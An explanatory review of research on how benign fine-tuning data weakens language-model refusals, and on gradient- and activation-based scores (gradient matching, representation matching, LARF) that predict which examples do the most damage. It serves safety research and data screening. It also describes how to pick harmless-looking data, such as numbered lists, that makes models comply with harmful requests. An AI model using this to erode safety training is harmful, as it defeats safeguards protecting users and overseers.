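# Predicting which harmless fine-tuning data will weaken a model's refusals, from gradients and activations

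## How harmless data can weaken refusals, and what a similarity score measures

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical questions. Each example pairs an instruction with the answer the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable.

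Developers train chat models to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones. Later fine-tuning can undo some of this safety training, even when the data is benign, meaning that it contains no harmful requests or harmful answers. The fall in how reliably a model refuses is usually called safety degradation. Some benign examples contribute far more to it than others, and since 2024 several research groups have built scores that try to identify those examples before training starts. Most of the scores compare each candidate with a small reference set of harmful examples.

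This work began with a finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate every reply for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies rated 5, before fine-tuning and after one pass through the data.

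| Model | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

This is much less than deliberate sabotage achieves. Five passes over 100 openly harmful examples took the same two models to 91.8% and 80.0%. But the damage in the Alpaca and Dolly runs was unintended. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse, while extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that being helpful may conflict with being harmless, but did not decide between these explanations. They also pointed out that an attacker might look for the benign examples that do the most damage.

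Most later studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a safety-trained model's ASR is near zero, and that benign fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples can sometimes raise it to its maximum.

Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken refusals. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. Harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two through the data and then fell back. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, had become more harmful on average. Benign fine-tuning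 therefore tends to weaken refusals, but how much depends on the model, the data and the training settings. A score for individual examples has to work despite that variation.

### Why reading the text is not enough

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can screen the examples they upload, but some screening tools miss most harmful examples. Qi and colleagues tested three tools on 100 openly harmful instructions. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17, Perspective flagged 4, and Detoxify flagged 6. Their GPT-4 judge, a stronger screener, gave all 100 examples the top harm score.

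Screening benign data with a stronger model does not help much, because the text contains nothing harmful to detect. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, make this point about toxicity filters such as Meta's Llama Guard, which are built to flag clearly harmful content. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Follow the Gradient*. They had a language model grade the safety of every example in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, and removed the worst-graded fifth. A small Qwen model trained on the remainder complied with 47.3% of harmful requests under an automated jailbreak attack, compared with 47.7% when trained on the full set. Filtering helped similarly little for a Llama and an Olmo model.

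What matters, then, is what an example does to the model, and that calls for a different kind of measurement.

### Gradients and the first-order estimate

Training reduces the loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the target answer. The loss is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, then averaging over the tokens. It is near zero when the model assigns each of these tokens a probability near one.

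The gradient of an example is the direction and size of the change in the weights that most quickly raises the loss on that example. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient has one number per weight, so a model with seven billion weights has a gradient of seven billion numbers. A list of numbers like this is a vector, which you can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction.

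What follows relies almost entirely on two vector operations, the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. Its magnitude scales with the length of each vector. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions.

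Now suppose the model takes one training step on an example $z$. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on $z$, $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ for its gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The new weights are

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta).$$

What happens to the loss on some other example $z'$? For a small enough move, the loss changes by roughly its own gradient dotted with the move:

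$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

The move is $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. Put that in and rearrange, and the fall in the loss on $z'$ is

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta).$$

This is the first-order estimate. It leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the step size, and it uses the gradients at only one point, though gradients change during training.

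To compute a safety score, let $z'$ be a harmful request paired with an answer that complies, and let $z$ be a benign candidate. A large positive dot product between their gradients predicts that training on the candidate will make the harmful answer more probable. For this purpose, *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) introduced gradient matching, which ranks candidates by how closely their gradients align with those of a harmful reference set.

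In a toy model with two weights, the harmful example has gradient (0.6, 0.8), the candidate has gradient (3, 4), and $\eta$ is 0.01. The dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the predicted fall in loss on the harmful answer is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The loss is an average per token, so over a ten-token answer this fall makes the whole answer about 1.65 times as probable. A candidate with gradient (−4, 3) has a gradient as long as the first candidate's but perpendicular to the harmful one. The dot product is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so the predicted change is zero. For a candidate with gradient (−3, −4), the predicted loss rises by 0.05, so training on it should make the harmful answer less likely.

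The formula predicts the loss on particular harmful answers, but people care about whether the model refuses. He and colleagues acknowledge that the two may not correspond, and their main gradient method also subtracts each candidate's similarity to safe answers to the same requests.

### Where the estimate comes from, and how far to trust it

The derivation is older than its use in safety. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used it in a method they named TracIn, which traces a model's prediction back to the training examples behind it. Their idealised measure adds up the fall in loss on a test example at every step that used a given training example. Since that would mean replaying the whole training run, the practical version saves the weights at a few checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and sums the first-order estimate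 over those:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i).$$

On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, TracIn's estimates of the change in loss over single training steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. This supports the algebra, but it is weak evidence about a language model a few hundred steps later, because the network had only 240,000 weights and each estimate covered one step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls TracIn's idealised setting of one example per step and plain gradient descent unrealistic in practice. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that using only selected checkpoints may also reduce accuracy.

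*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to choosing fine-tuning data for language models. Engineers usually train these models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using a running record of past gradients, so the step does not follow the raw gradient. LESS therefore replaces the candidate's gradient with the step Adam would take, and gets the record by first training briefly on a random sample of the data. To keep the vectors small, it computes gradients only for LoRA (low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights), then compresses each one to 8,192 numbers. Training on the 5% of data that LESS ranked highest for a target skill often beat training on all of it. So a first-order score can be useful over a real fine-tuning run, at least when the goal is to teach a skill. Damage to refusals is a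 different target, and He and colleagues use a simpler version of the score, computed only at the start of training.

### Long gradients and short answers

Suppose a third candidate in the toy model has gradient (10, 0). Its dot product with the harmful gradient is 6, so its predicted fall in loss is 0.06, and it outranks the candidate at (3, 4). It ranks higher only because its gradient is larger, since (3, 4) points in exactly the same direction as the harmful gradient and (10, 0) is about 53 degrees off.

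In real data, this bias makes raw dot products heavily favour short answers. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer, and Xia and colleagues found that longer answers tend to have smaller gradients, presumably because the tokens' gradients partly cancel. In their experiments, the preference for short answers led to markedly worse selections. He and colleagues found the same preference when scoring for safety, as did Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, who also observed that the short-answer examples with high scores did not always do more damage.

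Normalising the gradients, which means dividing each one by its length before comparing them, fixes this. The candidates become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and their cosine similarities with the harmful gradient are 1 and 0.6, so the candidate that points in the same direction as the harmful gradient now ranks first. However, a longer gradient moves the model further in plain gradient descent. Because cosine similarity ignores length, it can rank candidates only by direction and can't predict how much the loss will fall.

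### Similar activations are a different matter

Gradients take a lot of computation, and representation matching takes less. It runs each example through the model, records its representation (the vector of internal activations at a chosen layer and token), and compares that with the representations of harmful examples. He et al. use the last layer's activations at the final token of the answer and rank candidates by cosine similarity.

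No derivation like the one above connects that similarity to a change in loss. He and colleagues present it as a hypothesis: examples that sit near harmful ones inside the model should push training along a similar path. A little algebra shows what the hypothesis leaves out. As Reddy and colleagues note in describing their own method, a layer's gradient is built from two ingredients at each token, the activations coming into the layer and an error signal coming back from the loss. For a single token, with activations $a$ and error signal $e$ for one example and $a'$ and $e'$ for the other, the dot product of the two gradients factors neatly:

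$$\nabla\cdot\nabla' = (a\cdot a')\,(e\cdot e').$$

Comparing activations captures something like the left-hand factor and ignores the right-hand one. For example, the same harmful request can be paired with an answer that complies or one that refuses. Just before the first word of the answer, the model has processed the same text in both cases, so its activations are identical. The errors differ because one example trains the model towards "Sure" and the other towards "Sorry", and the two gradients can point in opposite directions.

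Representation matching may still work if, in practice, similar activations tend to come with similar errors, but evidently they sometimes don't. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, He and colleagues found the opposite of what the method's ranking predicted. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples it ranked highest led to an attack success rate of 18.3%, while fine-tuning on the 100 it ranked lowest led to 47.3%. They attribute such failures to representations not tracking the updates that training makes.

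### Three ways to test a score

A score is a prediction, and checking it requires fine-tuning models and counting refusals. The effect of a single example is too small to distinguish from the noise of the training run, so researchers test groups of examples instead, using methods that address different questions.

The most common test is to train on the top-ranked examples alone and compare the result with training on an equal number picked at random. He and colleagues do this with 100 examples and five runs per condition. Random picks from Alpaca gave an average ASR of 13.0% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so relying on a single run could mislead badly. This test can show that a score finds an especially harmful subset, but it doesn't assess the middle of the ranking. Without a comparison against the lowest-ranked examples, it also can't show that higher-ranked examples do more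 harm than lower-ranked ones. The selected examples often share one format, and a model trained on them may answer oddly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions gave one-character replies to safety questions, and Llama Guard marked many of those replies as unsafe. A high ASR of that sort would reflect a failure to give proper answers more than compliance with harmful requests.

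A more demanding test is to cut the whole ranking into bands, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and check whether safety falls steadily from the lowest band to the highest. Wang and colleagues argue for scoring the full range because methods that only identify extremes generalise poorly to examples of intermediate risk. A steady trend is much better evidence that the ranking predicts safety loss than one harmful subset. But the trend describes averages, so a band can behave as predicted even if many of its examples are misranked. The test also trains on each band without the data it would normally be mixed with.

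Someone preparing a real dataset would want to know what happens after removing the top-ranked examples and training on the rest. Reddy and colleagues test their score this way. One of their comparisons removes the same amount of data at random, which is necessary because training on less data may itself change how much a model degrades. If the model still degrades after the top-ranked examples are removed, the score may be wrong, or the remaining data may do enough damage without the worst examples.

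Li and colleagues tested their own activation-based score and the two-sided gradient score of He and colleagues in two experiments on Llama 3 8B, using the same set of harmful requests in both. In the first, training on the 1,000 top-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 52% with the activation score and 49% with the gradient score, against 25% for randomly chosen examples. In the second, they removed the 2,000 top-ranked examples from 10,000 medical questions and trained on the rest. The ASR was 28.75% with the activation score, about the same as the random baseline's 29.25%, and 32.75% with the gradient score, slightly worse than the baseline. The two experiments used different datasets and automated judges, so their figures aren't exactly comparable. Even so, a score that finds very damaging examples in one dataset may do little to protect a model trained on another.

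## Gradient and representation matching on Alpaca and Dolly

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that benign data can weaken refusals, but they did not work out which examples are responsible. In 2024, He and colleagues asked whether one part of a benign dataset causes most of this effect and, if so, what its examples have in common. The lead author, Luxi He, gave a best-paper talk on the work at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) described their study as the only earlier work aimed explicitly at this problem.

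The candidates came from Alpaca and Dolly. Before scoring them, He and colleagues used keyword searches to remove harmful entries and examples that teach a model to refuse, which they found by looking for phrases such as "It is not appropriate". Removing the refusals makes the test more demanding, because otherwise a score could make its lowest-ranked examples look safe simply by ranking refusals last.

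### How the two methods choose examples

Both methods use Llama-2-7B-Chat for scoring and the same ten harmful examples. Each example consists of a request for help with something illegal and an answer that complies. He et al. drew them at random from the illegal-activity requests among the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi et al. had used to weaken refusals deliberately.

Representation matching compares final-token activations and does not use safe answers. For each of the ten harmful examples, it picks the candidates with the highest cosine similarity, then combines these picks into one set. A candidate therefore needs to resemble only one of the harmful examples to be selected.

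Gradient matching calculates the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening words usually show whether the model is refusing or helping. It then normalises the gradient of that loss to remove the bias towards short answers, which gives a vector $g(z)$ for each candidate $z$. Averaging the normalised gradients of the ten harmful examples gives $g_{\text{harm}}$.

The method also needs a safe reference set, which pairs the same ten requests with safe answers. He and colleagues generated these with an already aligned model. Some are near-identical refusals, and others explain in varied wording why the model won't help. Their average is $g_{\text{safe}}$, and a candidate's score is

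$$s(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

He and colleagues call this bidirectional anchoring, though a plainer name is a two-sided reference. Apart from the effect of normalising, the first term is a first-order estimate of how much a training step on $z$ would lower the loss on the harmful answers, and the second is the same estimate for the safe answers. Their difference predicts how far the step would shift the model from refusing towards complying.

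The averages also save computation. The score can be rewritten as $g(z)\cdot(g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}})$, so each candidate needs comparing with only one vector, however large the reference sets are.

### The main test

He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on only the 100 highest-ranked examples. They updated all of its weights, using batches of 20 and five passes through the data, so each run took 25 updates. They then gave the model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, and had GPT-3.5 rate each reply for harm from 1 to 5. Their ASR counts only replies rated 5, which excludes replies that agree to help but give no real detail, because they instructed GPT-3.5 to rate those 2.

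Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 0%. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Top 100 by representation matching | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| Top 100 by gradient matching | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

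Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so on Alpaca, 100 well-chosen harmless examples did about as much damage as 100 harmful ones. They also did more damage than the whole dataset, but that comparison is less reliable because the whole-dataset runs made a single pass in batches of 128, and training settings affect how much a model degrades.

Neither method is clearly better on Alpaca. He and colleagues also measured the share of replies that contain none of the usual refusal phrases, which was 94.6% for representation matching and 95.8% for gradient matching. Fine-tuning on either set of examples nearly eliminated refusals, so the gap in ASR mostly reflects how harmful the judge found the replies. On Dolly, gradient matching did much better on average, though its results varied a lot from run to run.

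The figure people usually quote from He and colleagues, an ASR above 70%, comes from representation matching on Alpaca. Later papers sometimes credit it to gradient matching, as Reddy and colleagues do, probably because the abstract gives the figure shortly after describing the two-sided score, which only gradient matching uses. The highest ASR that He and colleagues report for gradient matching is 66.5%.

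### Why subtracting the safe answers matters

Using $g_{\text{harm}}$ alone can mislead. Suppose $g_{\text{harm}}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so they point in similar directions. Some overlap is plausible in practice too, since both sets of answers respond to the same requests.

A candidate at (0.71, 0.71) lies halfway between $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$. Its dot product with $g_{\text{harm}}$ is 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 0.99. A second candidate at (0, 1) gets 0.8, so the first ranks higher on harm alone. But the first candidate's dot product with $g_{\text{safe}}$ is also 0.99, so its two-sided score is zero. Training on it should make refusing more likely by as much as it makes complying more likely. The second candidate's two-sided score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it ranks above the first.

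Because of the subtraction, an example can also rank highly without closely resembling the harmful examples, even as measured by the dot product. A candidate at (−0.71, 0.71) has a dot product of 0.14 with the harmful average and −0.14 with the safe one, so its two-sided score is 0.28. That is higher than the scores of the other two candidates, but half of it comes from making refusals less likely.

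He and colleagues compared the two versions by training on the 100 highest-ranked and the 100 lowest-ranked examples under each.

| Dataset | Reference set | Top 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% (17.2) | 53.1% (10.5) |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% (5.5) | 3.8% (1.3) |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% (1.2) | 47.9% (16.1) |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% (17.4) | 17.5% (12.0) |

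The ranking doesn't work when it uses only harmful examples for comparison. On Alpaca, the top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples both weakened refusals far more than random data did, and the bottom-ranked examples were slightly worse. This gap is small compared with the run-to-run variation, so it could be chance. Chance doesn't explain the result on Dolly, where the examples least similar to harm gave nearly ten times the ASR of the most similar ones. He and colleagues suspect that something else about the lowest-ranked examples raises the ASR, but they did not identify it.

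Adding safe answers put both datasets in the expected order. The result is clearer on Alpaca, where the bottom 100 also did less damage than random data. On Dolly, the bottom 100 gave an ASR of 17.5%, against 8.2% for random data. Those runs were too noisy to show that the lowest-ranked Dolly examples are worse than average, but there's no sign that they are safer. The comparison also leaves out the examples ranked between the top and bottom. When Wang and colleagues later tested the full range, damage fell steadily with rank in only one of six settings for gradient matching and in none for representation matching.

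### Ranking examples within one kind of task

Alpaca and Dolly mix many kinds of request, which makes it hard to tell whether a score identifies damaging examples or just a damaging type of task. The math problems in GSM8K are more uniform. He et al. used each method to select 100 GSM8K examples and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on each set as before.

Fine-tuning on random GSM8K examples already gave an average ASR of 41.0%. The top 100 examples by gradient matching raised it to 53.4%, and the bottom 100 lowered it to 19.4%. With representation matching, the top set did less damage than the bottom set on this dataset, whereas with gradient matching the top set did more damage on all three datasets. He and colleagues prefer gradients mainly because of this reversal, even though gradients take more compute and gave a slightly lower ASR on Alpaca.

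They also checked whether the safer examples still taught mathematics. The original model answered 18.4% of 500 test problems correctly. Accuracy rose to 21.0% after training on either the top 100 or random examples, and to 19.2% after training on the bottom 100. He and colleagues take this as evidence that their method can find data that is still useful but does much less harm.

The ASR results make that idea attractive, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence about usefulness either way. None of the three sets improved the model by more than 2.6 points, and with 500 problems, sampling error alone is nearly two points. If the bottom 100 taught the model somewhat less, this test would probably not detect it. The ASR for the bottom 100 also had a standard deviation of 16 points, so some runs must have had a considerably higher ASR than the average. Choosing the 100 safest examples is also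 different from cleaning a large dataset, where Reddy and colleagues later found that removing examples by this score barely changed the ASR.

### Do the selected examples damage other models?

Scoring requires access to a model's weights and takes time, so it would help if the scores from one model held for others. He and colleagues used the Alpaca examples they had selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat to train the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 7B Instruct. They chose only models that also have a public version without safety training, reasoning that their experiments would then give attackers nothing new.

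| Model trained | Random 100 | Representation matching | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (did the scoring) | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones on every model, but their advantage was smaller on models other than the one used for scoring. For representation matching, the advantage was 58 points on the scoring model, 43 on the larger Llama 2, 31 on Llama 3 and 15 on Gemma. Gradient matching followed the same pattern, falling from about 54 points to 15. Part of the decline occurs because random data damages the other models more, which limits how much further selected data can raise the damage.

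It's harder to say how much of the decline comes from the scores themselves. Scoring Alpaca again with Gemma, for example, would show whether Gemma's own top 100 did more damage than the borrowed ones. Without that comparison, the weaker result might mean that the ranking suits Gemma poorly, or that no 100 Alpaca examples would do much more damage. Gemma's training also used a lower learning rate. The transfer tests don't include the lowest-ranked examples, so they support only the claim that the examples at the top of one model's ranking tend to be worse than average for other models.

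Dolly examples selected using the 7-billion-parameter model were more harmful to the 13-billion-parameter model. Those selected by representation matching gave an ASR of 31.8% on the smaller model and 63.1% on the larger one, while those selected by gradient matching gave 53.3% and 64.3%. Random Dolly examples also did more damage to the larger model, with an ASR of 19.7% compared with 8.2% on the smaller one. The selected examples' effect on the larger model would make sense if they share some property that affects many models, such as the way their answers are laid out.

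### How much the settings matter

The ten harmful reference examples all concern illegal activity, although the test requests cover many kinds of harm. He and colleagues speculate that a single category works well because its gradients are more alike, which makes their average less noisy. But with ten hate-speech examples instead, the top 100 from Alpaca gave an average ASR of 40.2%, compared with 66.5% for the illegal-activity set. The bottom 100 gave 11.1%, close to the figure for random data.

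He and colleagues also varied the safe answers, using the hate-speech set. Near-identical refusals alone gave an ASR of 34.8% for the top 100 and 6.7% for the bottom 100. Varied refusals alone gave 24.1% and 6.9%. They conclude that combining the two makes the ranking more reliable. The evidence for this is thin, since the standard deviations for the top 100 ranged from 12 to 20 points, and the combined set gave the highest ASR of the three for the bottom 100, where a better ranking should give a lower one.

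The size of the harmful set made a bigger difference. Cutting it from ten examples to five reduced the ASR of the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%, not far above random selection. Using the first five answer tokens instead of ten had a smaller effect, reducing the ASR to 44.8%. He et al. give a single figure for each setting, without the spread, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a reference set of five seems too small to rely on, and it would be useful to know whether a different random ten would have worked as well.

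When He and colleagues trained on the 100 top-scoring GSM8K examples, batches of 10 or 20 weakened refusals much more than batches of 50. They point out that each example is scored separately, so the scores should describe training better when each update averages over fewer examples.

That may be part of the reason, but a simpler one is that smaller batches mean more updates for a fixed number of passes, and more updates can move the model further. Another of their comparisons suggests that something like this is happening. After a single pass, reducing the batch size from 20 to 10 raised the ASR of the top 100 from 48.8% to 55.8%, and that of the bottom 100 from 7.3% to 23.5%. If smaller batches mainly made the score more accurate, the gap between top and bottom should have widened, but it narrowed by about nine percentage points.

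In the same comparison, five updates (one pass over 100 examples in batches of 20) raised the ASR from near zero to almost half. This strengthens the case for scoring at the start of training, because the gradients have less time to change than in a long run.

### Lists and mathematics

He and colleagues read the selected examples and found that every Alpaca example at the top of the representation ranking had a numbered or bulleted list as its answer. A typical example pairs a request for five ways to motivate yourself with five numbered tips. The gradient ranking was more varied. With the illegal-activity reference set, 45 of the top 100 examples were requests for a list, and many of the others were requests for several steps or items. With the hate-speech set, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit-conversion questions. In Dolly, about half of the top examples had answers that began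 as a list.

To check whether these formats weaken refusals by themselves, He and colleagues built training sets of 100 Alpaca examples without using either score. They found lists and mathematics questions by searching for instructions such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate". They also took random examples and rewrote the answers to look like lists, sometimes just by putting "1." at the start, as they did with an essay on the importance of voting.

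| 100 Alpaca examples | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Random lists | 39.4% (7.0) |
| Random answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% (5.4) |
| Random mathematics | 56.3% (10.0) |
| Top 100 by gradient matching | 66.5% (5.5) |
| Top 100 by representation matching | 71.0% (2.0) |

The rewriting experiment is the most informative because it changes the layout of the answers and leaves their content almost untouched. The attack success rate still rose more than fourfold, so the format of an answer can weaken refusals by itself, at least on this model.

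He et al. think the scores find more than format, because their selected lists did more damage than random lists. In the samples they publish, however, most of the random lists are comma-separated words, while the top representation matches are numbered, with one item per line. Some of the gap between 39.4% and 71.0% could therefore come from the numbering.

The rewritten answers make a better comparison. They account for 42.5 of the 58 points that separate random data from the best selected set, or nearly three-quarters. Gradient matching is only 11 points above them. The remaining difference might reflect something deeper that the scores detect, or natural lists might just teach the format better than essays with a number added to the front. A fair test would rank only numbered lists and compare the top with the bottom, but He and colleagues did not run one.

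GSM8K comes closest to such a test, since its examples are all maths word problems. Gradient matching still separated more damaging examples from less damaging ones there, which is the best evidence that it picks up more than the broad type of task. Representation matching has no comparable evidence. Its one result on a uniform dataset was the opposite of the prediction, and on Alpaca it selected only lists, so its large effect there may come mostly from layout.

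Mathematics is also a less uniform category than it appears in the table. He and colleagues note that the damage varied considerably between runs and depended on which questions they sampled. They leave open whether some narrower feature of the questions is responsible.

The test requests may exaggerate the effect of lists. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a particular style makes a model more vulnerable to harmful requests in the same style. Many harmful requests call for a list. Of the five AdvBench requests that He and colleagues reproduce, one asks for step-by-step instructions, one for a tutorial and one for an outline of steps. A model fine-tuned on numbered lists has been trained to answer requests of this form, and it might refuse more often when harmful requests call for a paragraph.

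*When Style Breaks Safety* also tests adding a small amount of safety training data written in the same styles as the fine-tuning data. Across three models and two instruction datasets, this preserved refusals better than the alternatives tested. If much of the damage comes through style, as the rewriting experiment suggests, a developer may be able to prevent it without scoring individual examples to find the worst ones.

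### Why the first words might matter

He and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the damage. One is that the selected data pushes the weights in a direction similar to harmful data. The gradients of list examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 with the harmful gradients, and those of GSM8K examples had 0.01. Five random samples from the general data averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

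The difference between lists and random data is therefore consistent, but the similarities are tiny. A cosine of 0.05 means the two directions are almost at right angles. By the first-order estimate, a small step on such a list lowers the loss on harmful answers by only a twentieth as much as an equally long step along the harmful direction. Yet 100 random lists produced an ASR of 39.4%, more than half the ASR from 100 openly harmful examples.

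The figure for random data fits this explanation even less well. A negative cosine implies that training should make harmful answers less likely, but random Alpaca examples raised the ASR from 0% to 13.0%. These cosines also measure similarity to harmful examples alone, and that version of the score failed to rank Alpaca or Dolly correctly. Perhaps the gradients become more alike during training, which a measurement at the start would miss. He et al. suggest that future work take gradients at several points during training. It's also possible that most of the damage happens in some other way.

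Their second explanation is about how answers begin. They cite earlier research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, such as the words of an apology. Training on lists might replace that opening with "1.", after which the model continues with the first step. For this to work, the model only has to get past the point where it would normally refuse, and refusals don't have to become less likely in general.

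This explanation fits the results better. It accounts for how putting a number in front of an ordinary essay can do so much damage, and why a gradient from just the first ten answer tokens is enough to rank examples. It also raises the possibility that gradient matching favours lists because it uses only the opening of each answer, where a list is easy to tell from other text. But that can't be the whole reason, because representation matching uses the last token of the answer and selected even more lists.

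## Scoring activations at the layers most tied to refusal

He et al. compared activations at the model's last layer, and their ranking was reversed on GSM8K. The choice of layer may be partly responsible. Each layer of a language model revises the activations it receives, and the last layer's output is used directly to predict the next token. At the end of an answer there is almost nothing left to predict, so the last layer's activations there may contain little information about whether the answer complied or refused. Layers nearer the middle may contain more.

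Li and colleagues compute their activation score, Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF), by looking for the layer that most affects whether the model refuses and then comparing examples at that layer.

### How LARF chooses a layer

The search uses 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill time". Safety-trained models wrongly refuse some of these, so a small change inside the model can alter how many it refuses. Li and colleagues skip the first ten layers because previous work found little sign of safety behaviour there. They take the remaining layers one at a time and scale each layer's weights up and down by 10% and then by 20%. Each time, they generate the first 32 tokens of every reply and count the refusals.

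Write $c_l^{+}(\alpha)$ for the number of refusals when layer $l$ is strengthened by a fraction $\alpha$, and $c_l^{-}(\alpha)$ for the number when it is weakened by the same fraction. The layer's sensitivity is

$$k_l = \max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha)-c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

LARF picks the layer with the highest value. For Llama 3 8B, this was layer 13, with a value of 370. This means that the strengthened model refused either 37 (at 10%) or 74 (at 20%) more of the 110 requests than the weakened model did. LARF also picked layer 13 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it picked layer 18 for Qwen2.5 7B.

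Li and colleagues tested whether a layer that controls refusals is also the best place to compare training examples. They ranked Alpaca at every layer from 11 to 31 and fine-tuned Llama 3 on each layer's top 1,000 examples. Layer 13's selection gave the highest ASR on all three test collections. The deepest layers' selections tended to contain the same examples as one another but different ones from layer 13's. These results are the best evidence that the last layer is a poor place to measure resemblance, at least for this model.

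### What LARF's ranking finds

LARF's reference set has 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories in an existing safety dataset. Each request comes with one answer that complies and one that refuses. LARF records the chosen layer's output at the token that ends each answer, and averages these activations into $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$. A candidate with activations $r$ gets the score

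$$s = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}).$$

This score applies the same two-sided reference to activations, measuring how far the candidate lies in the direction from refusing to complying. When Li and colleagues dropped the safe half of the score, the top-ranked examples did less damage and the bottom-ranked ones did more.

The table gives the ASR on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, after LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies.

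| Model and data | Before | Random | LARF top | LARF bottom | Gradient matching top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 9.5% | 39.3% | 78.5% | 5.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 3.5% | 51.0% | 85.0% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 6.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
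| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 6.0% | 36.0% | 86.5% | 9.5% | 60.5% |

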